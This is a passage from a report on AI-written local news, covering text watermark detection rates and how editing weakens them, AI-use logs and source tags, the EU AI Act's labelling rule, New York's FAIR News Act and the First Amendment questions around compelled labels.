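| 100 words, unedited | 60 | 2 | About 1 in 40 |
| 1,600 words, half rewritten | 880 | 4 | About 1 in 30,000 |

A score of 2 is too weak to justify accusing anyone. If people had written all 186,507 articles in the national audit, a threshold of 2 would have wrongly flagged over 4,000 of them. Raising the threshold to 4 would have reduced that to about six, but the test would then miss the half-rewritten 400-word article.

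Watermarks are also harder to detect in local news because the model has hardly any choice of words in sentences such as "The board voted 5–2 to close Lincoln Elementary". If half the words in the 400-word article are fixed in this way, only about half of those fixed words will be green, and z will be about 2 before anyone edits the article.

### Watermarks in use

Google uses a watermark called SynthID-Text in its Gemini models, according to *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026). Anthropic adopted a version of it for Claude in 2026 because of European Union law. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark doesn't favor particular words overall. When "overcast" and "grey" would both fit a sentence, a model normally chooses between them with a random number. With the watermark on, a secret key and the preceding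 few words determine the choice instead, and someone with the key can check whether a text follows those choices.

Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide, including when other companies use Claude in their own products. McClatchy built its rewriting tool on Claude, so the tool's new articles should carry the watermark if it runs on one of the models listed in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Readers can't check for it because Anthropic restricts the detector to approved organizations. These can include media companies and fact-checkers, so a rival newspaper could apply for access and test McClatchy's unlabelled stories.

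OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would watermark text by default only in the European Union, as Rijo reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). Companies elsewhere that build on its models can switch the watermark on. Advance Local's rewrite desk in Cleveland uses an in-house version of ChatGPT, so its drafts probably have no watermark unless the company asked for one. A publisher that wants to avoid watermarks can run an open-weight model on its own computers.

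In OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, its detector found the watermark in about 95% of passages of 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, but only about 80% of passages half as long. The detector was set to flag about 1% of unmarked text by mistake. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. The French company Mistral reports detection rates of 91% to 95% with 0.1% false positives in *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2, 2026. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable because they tested different texts.

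Editing lowers detection rates far more than brevity does. 樊 (2026) reports in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article for a Chinese science newspaper, that OpenAI's detection rate on 400-token texts fell from 92% to 66% when testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

That drop is steeper than the green-list example would suggest, probably because each choice also depends on the words before it. If it depends on the previous four, the pattern survives at a given word only if all five words are unchanged. With a quarter of the words replaced at random, the chance of that is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. An editor who changes a quarter of the words, scattered throughout a story, could therefore remove more of the watermark than one who rewrites its entire second half.

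Outside tests have had mixed results. *ByteMark* (2026) found that several watermarks, including SynthID, still worked well for telling marked text from human text after software randomly deleted 15% of the words. But this means only that marked texts usually score higher than human ones. Many can still fall below a detection threshold that a company set using unedited text.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports much worse results. A version of SynthID from a research toolkit detected only 20% of the texts it had watermarked and wrongly flagged 5.4% of human-written texts. Paraphrasing removed the watermark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it. Google's own service may well do better than the toolkit, but the paraphrasing result is consistent with OpenAI's figures.

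Theory also suggests that watermarks will be harder to detect in factual writing, where a model's wording tends to be predictable. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that OpenAI's design is harder to detect than two earlier ones when the wording is predictable. They trace this to a detail that OpenAI could change and propose a more efficient detector.

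### What a detected watermark would prove

Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this", a distinction many newspaper policies depend on. Translation makes the problem worse. If a reporter writes a story in Spanish and uses Claude to translate it, every English word comes from Claude, so the translation carries a full watermark even though a person did all the reporting and the original writing.

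It is less clear whether proofreading with Claude leaves a detectable watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that human text could trigger the detector even if Claude had only proofread it. Two days later, Anthropic said that a handful of corrections might be too few to register. Both statements can be true, depending on how much Claude changes. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that proofread text may carry a mark while a fully AI-written article can still run without a label.

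A watermark is best used as a reason to ask the newspaper how it produced a story. CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) advises journalists not to treat such tools as definitive tests of what is real. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

### Logs, source tags and outside certification

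A newspaper can record more about how its articles were made than any detector could recover from the text. An AI-use log lists which tool a reporter used, what she asked it to do and who checked the result. Ideally, she also keeps the model's first draft. At one minute an article, logging 100 AI-assisted articles a week would take 100 minutes and cost $50 at the $30 an hour assumed earlier. Software could save the prompts and drafts automatically, but it would miss the use of a chatbot on a reporter's phone.

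Readers can't see a private log, but source tags make part of its information public. IPTC has standard codes for how people or software made a piece of media, including one for content that a generative model created. Newsrooms mostly use the codes for pictures, but Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages to search engines, has a field for them that also works for articles.

Website software can add a tag when an editor fills in a form. *Drupal and C2PA* (Pagano, 2026) describes an add-on for Drupal, a common system for running websites, that records an editor's choice about an AI-made image and writes the visible label. The article's own code contains a similar tag for text, recording that AI translated the page.

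Anyone can read a source tag, but the tag alone doesn't show whether it is true. Tags would still make an audit easier. Russell and colleagues had to search 200 articles for disclosures by hand. If newspapers used a common tag, researchers could collect it from every article automatically and find newspapers that tag everything as human-written while a detector flags half of it as machine-written.

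Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, started the Journalism Trust Initiative, in which news outlets publish answers to detailed questions about their ownership, finances, corrections and editorial methods. An independent auditor can then check the answers. The auditor examines how an outlet works and doesn't certify individual articles, so a certified newspaper could still publish an AI story without a label.

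| Method | Who pays | Who can verify | Could a small paper run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content credentials | The publisher | Anyone with compatible software, but only who signed the article and whether it has changed | Only if its website supplier builds them in |
| Text watermark | The AI company | Organizations that the AI company approves | It has nothing to run, but may not get access to a detector |
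| AI-use log | The publisher, in staff time | Editors and anyone they show it to | Yes |
| Source tag | The publisher, mainly to set it up | Anyone can read it, but not confirm it | Yes, if its website software supports it |
| Journalism Trust Initiative | Usually the publisher, sometimes with a sponsor's help | An auditor, who sees internal records | With difficulty, because of the paperwork and the audit |

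A paper with three reporters could keep a log and add tags, and an outsider could check them without reading every article. Suppose 8% of a newspaper's unlabelled articles began as model drafts, as in the earlier example of a loosely applied threshold. An auditor picks 50 unlabelled articles at random and asks for the notes and drafts behind each one. If those records are accurate, the auditor has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.92⁵⁰) of finding at least one hidden AI draft. At ten minutes an article, the check would take a little over eight hours. A state press association could hire one auditor to visit all its members. A reporter who had used a chatbot on her own phone could leave it out of the log, but the auditor would still ask for her notes, and she would have to invent them if she had not attended the meeting she wrote about.

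## Disclosure law in the European Union and New York

An auditor needs a newspaper's permission to read its notes and drafts, unless a law gives someone the power to demand them. The European Union has had such a law since August 2, 2026. New York's legislature passed one in June, but the governor had not decided whether to sign it as of October 1. Both require labels on some AI text. A publisher can leave off the label in the EU if a person has properly checked the text, and could do so in New York if a person counts as the text's author.

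### The EU rule and its exception

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 50(4), reproduced in EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text to disclose this if the text is published to inform the public on "matters of public interest". Disclosure is not required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

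The European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets these terms in *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission counts local politics, public services, the courts, health and anything else that merits public debate as matters of public interest. It gives the example of an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, which needs a label unless someone has reviewed it.

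To qualify for the exception, a publisher must have someone with relevant knowledge review the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check, a quick sign-off or simply having an editorial policy isn't enough. If software makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. A publisher using a tool like McClatchy's therefore couldn't rely on the editing of the original article, and would have to review the AI version too.

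Under these rules, the school board story that a model drafted from a reporter's notes probably wouldn't need a label. The reporter had attended the meeting, so she was well placed to check the draft, and she corrected it. If her editor's five-minute read had been the only check, the publisher would have had a much weaker case for omitting the label.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission says the publisher should make the identity and contact details of the responsible person or company easy to find. Readers of an exempt article can therefore find out who is accountable for it, but get no notice that a model wrote it.

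Where the law requires a label, readers must be able to see it without special software by the time they first encounter the text. The Commission's example puts the label at the start of the article. A note at the bottom, like the one in Cleveland, would probably come too late, and a sentence in the terms of use would be too easy to miss.

The exception may be worth less to publishers than it seems. In the invented example used earlier, a checked article without a label earned $3 after the cost of the check. An unchecked article with a label would earn $6, even if the label put off a quarter of its readers. A publisher with those costs could lawfully earn more by printing the label and skipping the check, but its readers would see more errors.

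### Dates, fines and the code of practice

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package known as the digital omnibus. The package delayed only one of the Act's transparency duties, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*. That duty requires AI companies to mark their systems' output so that software can recognize it, for example with a watermark. Companies with systems already on the market got until December 2 to comply. Newspapers got no extra time to label text. They don't have to label articles published before August 2, but an article generated in July and published in September does need a label if nobody reviewed it.

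National market surveillance authorities, the agencies that police product rules in each EU country, do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office has a limited role, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The authorities can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from any person or organization with grounds to suspect a violation.

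Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A local publisher with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €60,000, which could still wipe out its profit for the year.

The European Commission published the final code of practice on June 10 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Signing it is voluntary. The authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, and may count that in their favor when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign have to show another way that they comply, and can expect more requests for information. News publishers have less reason to sign than most, because the Commission lets them rely on their existing editorial procedures to claim the exception.

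A reader has to suspect that a text is AI-written before she can complain, as with complaints to IPSO in Britain. If an authority then asks the publisher to justify the missing label, a log showing who checked what would be the obvious evidence.

### What New York's bill would require

The FAIR News Act would apply to news content that anyone can see or hear in New York, wherever the publisher is based. Its definition of news media includes newspapers, newsletters, podcasts and entertainment programming. The final text of the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a conspicuous notice at the top of any content that was "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI, and a spoken notice at the start of audio content.

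The bill doesn't define "substantially". Senators argued about what it meant and who would decide, as Whittaker (2026) reports in *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature*. Patricia Fahy, the bill's sponsor in the Senate, said that technology such as spell check wouldn't count, but that doesn't settle whether the school board story would.

Publishers don't have to label content that is eligible for copyright registration, and this exemption could matter more than the word "substantially". American copyright protects only human authorship, so an article written entirely by a model doesn't qualify. But Calvert (2026) notes in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use* that the US Copyright Office does not deny protection to a work just because its author used AI as an assistive tool, or because a larger work includes AI material. The New York State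 Broadcasters Association concludes in its *NY Legislative Update* that the law might have little practical effect, since nearly everything its members broadcast is eligible.

The school board story shows how hard the test would be to apply, since the reporter's editor would need a copyright lawyer to be sure of the result. The reporter's few small edits may not be enough to make her the author of the model's text, but she wrote any whole sentences in the article that remain from her notes.

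The exemption also gives publishers a new reason to avoid labels. A rival could take a label as a sign that nobody owns the copyright in the article, and copy it word for word.

The bill was once much broader. The New York State Senate's text of the original version, from July 2025, required a human worker with the power to reject or change AI content to review it before publication. That review came on top of the label, whereas in the EU a review replaces it. Employers would also have had to:

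- tell news workers when and how they used AI to create content;
- get workers' consent before training a model on their work, and give them a chance to bargain over payment;
- avoid using AI to cut jobs, hours or pay, or to take over workers' existing duties;
- protect confidential sources from AI tools.

Legislators removed all of this. An intermediate version on the New York State Senate website had the label rule but no penalties. The final version lets the state attorney general issue subpoenas and ask a court to stop violations. The court can impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offense and $5,000 for each later one, and the attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed.

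A $1,000 penalty for one article is modest. If a label costs a publisher $2, as in the earlier example, labelling is cheaper than risking the first penalty only when the chance of getting caught is above 1 in 500. But a court that treated 100 unlabelled articles as separate offenses could impose $496,000 in penalties, far more than the EU maximum for a small publisher.

### Where the bill stands

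The Senate passed the bill 53 to 7 and the Assembly passed it 130 to 1. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to sign or veto it, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). She had not yet decided on October 1, when the R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) appeared, and no decision seems to have been reported since. If she signs the bill, it takes effect 60 days later.

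In June, Whittaker thought Hochul was likely to sign, because she had approved a law requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers. But in November she vetoed a bill that would have required AI companies to warn users about inaccurate answers, although it too had passed almost unanimously. She objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and said it might present constitutional problems, according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*.

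The warning bill applied to software companies. A newspaper has a stronger constitutional claim to control what it prints, so anyone who doubted that bill has more reason to doubt this one. Instead of vetoing a bill or approving it as written, Hochul can sign it after legislators agree to amend it the following year. Clark (2026) reports in *Full list* that she made such deals on at least five of the 61 bills she had just decided.

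### Unions in favor, publishers against

The NewsGuild, the Writers Guild of America East, and unions for actors and directors supported the bill. Jon Schleuss, the NewsGuild's president, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them. McClatchy's guidelines, for example, disappeared from the Miami Herald's website.

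The unions got much less than they had hoped for. In the Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026), supporters praised the bill for requiring companies to cooperate with workers on journalistic standards and workplace protections. The final version doesn't require that. The guild still welcomed the bill's passage and called it a "legally sound guardrail".

Publishers and broadcasters opposed even the shorter bill. The broadcasters' association objected that a station could be liable for an accurate story because of the tools used to make it. A station could also be liable for an outside supplier's story without knowing that AI had written it. Diane Kennedy, who heads the New York News Publishers Association, said the attorney general would be able to investigate how journalists gather and report the news. This is a serious concern because the state's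 newspapers investigate the attorney general.

Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press fears that courts could halt the publication of material they consider noncompliant. The bill lets a court forbid the violation, so a paper could normally comply by adding the notice. But if the paper insisted that a reporter had written the article, it would have to choose between printing a notice it believed to be false and disobeying the court.

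R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, argues that small newsrooms will either label everything or give up AI, because they can't afford lawyers to review each article. Labelling everything would mislead readers about stories that a reporter wrote and a model only trimmed, because the required notice states that AI "substantially" created the content.

### Whether a state can make a newspaper print a notice

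The First Amendment protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak, and three Supreme Court cases are central to the dispute over AI labels.

In 1972 the Miami Herald published editorials against Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature. He demanded space to reply, as state law allowed. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law in Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), holding that the government can't take over editors' judgment about what goes into a newspaper. The justices also feared that editors would avoid controversial subjects if they had to print replies from the candidates they criticized.

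Businesses have less protection when they advertise. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court allowed Ohio to require such ads to mention those costs. A state can make advertisers include purely factual and uncontroversial statements about their services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

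NIFLA v. Becerra (2018) limited that principle. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court ruled five to four that the centers were likely to win their challenge, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than their own and abortion was a controversial subject. The majority also rejected a requirement that unlicensed centers disclose that they were unlicensed. It found that California hadn't shown that the problem the rule was meant to address was more than hypothetical, and that the rule was too burdensome.

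Supporters of AI labels can fairly argue from these cases that a label describes the newspaper's own product, takes one line and doesn't give space to anyone else. The majority in NIFLA said it was not questioning purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. New York also has better evidence of a real problem than California had, because the national audit found frequent errors in AI-generated articles and almost no disclosures.

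A news article isn't an advertisement, even if the newspaper sells it. Calvert, who writes on the First Amendment for the American Enterprise Institute, expects courts to apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state would have to show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly designed to serve it. Rottman adds that requiring a notice about one disputed technology, and no others, forces a newspaper to take a side in a public controversy. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* argues more broadly that the government generally can't compel even statements of fact.

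Rottman's objection seems overstated for a plain label such as "A model drafted this article", which includes no judgment about whether that is good or bad. But the bill's text helps his case, because legislators kept a finding that the government has a strong interest in preserving "human news work". A court could conclude that the label is meant partly to discourage AI use and protect jobs, not only to inform readers.

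The copyright exemption is another weakness. A model could write most of a story and insert a false quote, and the story might need no label because a reporter wrote the rest, while an accurate weather report written entirely by AI would need one. A court applying strict scrutiny would ask how this difference serves readers. Calvert also thinks the undefined word "substantially" could make the law unconstitutionally vague, since an editor can't know in advance when it applies.

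Since 1912, federal law has required newspapers and other periodicals that use a cheaper postal rate to mark paid articles as advertisements. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1913, but as a condition of the cheaper rate. New York might have a better chance in court with a similar condition. It offers local news outlets $30 million a year in payroll tax credits and could require those that take the credits to label AI drafts, although courts also limit the conditions a government can attach to a benefit.

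As written, the FAIR News Act would probably lose in court if a newspaper challenged a label on a news story. A narrower law against false claims about authorship, such as an invented reporter or a "No AI used" label on an AI article, would be easier to defend.

### What consumer protection law already covers

Federal law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against companies that mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. New York has a similar law, which also lets consumers sue for their losses or $50, whichever is greater. Neither law imposes a general duty to label AI text, and courts would give news articles far more protection than advertisements.

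These laws are most useful against false promises made to sell something. If a newspaper advertised subscriptions as "every story written by a person" and then published AI drafts, a regulator would have a straightforward case. A broken promise in a public AI policy could also support a case if subscribers relied on it. An article that is really an advertisement for the publisher's own products gets no special protection for looking like news.

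A newspaper that makes no promises about its use of AI faces much less legal risk, and most of the newspapers checked in the national audit had no public AI policy. Enforcing such promises without requiring them could encourage newspapers that have policies to delete those policies.

The FTC also has little authority over genuine nonprofits, such as the owner of the Chicago Sun-Times. State law may apply to them, but a reader of a free website would struggle to show that an unlabelled article had caused her a loss.

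### Three examples under both rules

The table applies the EU rule and the New York bill to three kinds of AI text, as if each article were available in both places.

| Example | EU rule | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI summary checked by an editor | No label, if the editor checked the facts and the publisher takes responsibility | Label, if nobody counts as the summary's author |
| Unedited automated local site | Label, on matters of public interest | Label |
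| Syndicated supplement nobody read | The newspaper probably has no duty, but the freelancer or supplier might | Label on any part with no human author, perhaps even if the newspaper didn't know |

The checked summary resembles the "What to Know" versions that McClatchy's tool makes. If an editor compares every sentence with the original article, finds no mistakes and changes nothing, she has done what the EU exception requires, but her work may not count in New York because checking a text doesn't make her its author. The publisher could still argue that the summary kept enough of the reporter's original wording to qualify for copyright.

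If an editor rewrites a machine-written summary in livelier prose without checking any facts, New York would probably let her publish it unlabelled because she wrote much of it, while the EU would require a label. The EU test is closer to what readers need, since it depends on whether someone looked for errors. New York's test is easier to investigate afterward, because a saved draft shows what an editor changed but not how carefully she read.

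The automated site is the easiest case, because the Commission's examples of sites that can't use the exception include one that posts AI articles on EU policy without deliberate human review. New York would also require a label, since no person wrote the articles. Prism's "AI" badge might have satisfied the EU rule if readers could easily see it, though the invented doctor beside it made the disclosure less clear. The Lexington-Concord Courier's notice on its About page would not satisfy the EU or New York rules.

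The EU rule covers a foreign publisher only if it foresees readers in the EU, and a site about Grand Traverse County, Michigan, could plausibly claim not to. New York's bill covers anything accessible in the state, but the attorney general would have to find the operator before enforcing the $1,000 penalty. Fahy told senators that soon after she introduced the bill, a site published an AI-written story that it had already passed. The site named no directors and no source.

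China addresses this problem by placing duties on the platforms that spread the content. Under labelling rules in force since September 2025, AI services must add visible labels and hidden marks, and platforms must check uploads for the marks. If a platform finds no mark but detects other signs of AI, it must label the post as suspected AI content. Under such a rule, Facebook could have put a notice on Prism's posts in Gallup without anyone tracing the company to Tel Aviv. Facebook would also have had to judge which news posts were AI-written, and some of its guesses would have been wrong. The EU only encourages platforms to preserve labels and help people detect AI content, unless the platforms used the AI themselves.

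The syndicated supplement is the hardest case for both rules. In the EU, the duty falls on whoever decides to use the AI and how. The Sun-Times only bought the finished section. King Features ordered it but had a policy against AI, so it could argue that the freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, had not used a chatbot on its behalf. Buscaglia was working professionally and so could have a duty of his own, but he was the one who had not disclosed using the chatbot. A list of summer novels may not be a matter of public interest, though an article giving health advice in the same section would be.

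New York's bill is stricter because it applies to the content and has no condition about what the publisher knew. Under the bill, the reading list could have needed a label if the chatbot wrote most of it. The Sun-Times might argue that the copyright exemption covered the whole supplement because a person had put it together. The bill doesn't specify whether "content" means the list or the supplement.

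If newspapers could be fined even when they didn't know an article was machine-written, they would have a reason to question their suppliers. The broadcasters consider this liability unfair, and it would be harsh on a station that had asked its supplier and received a false answer. But a paper that risked $5,000 for each unlabelled article would probably demand that its supplier sign a statement about AI use, or promise to pay any fine, before it bought another 64 pages.
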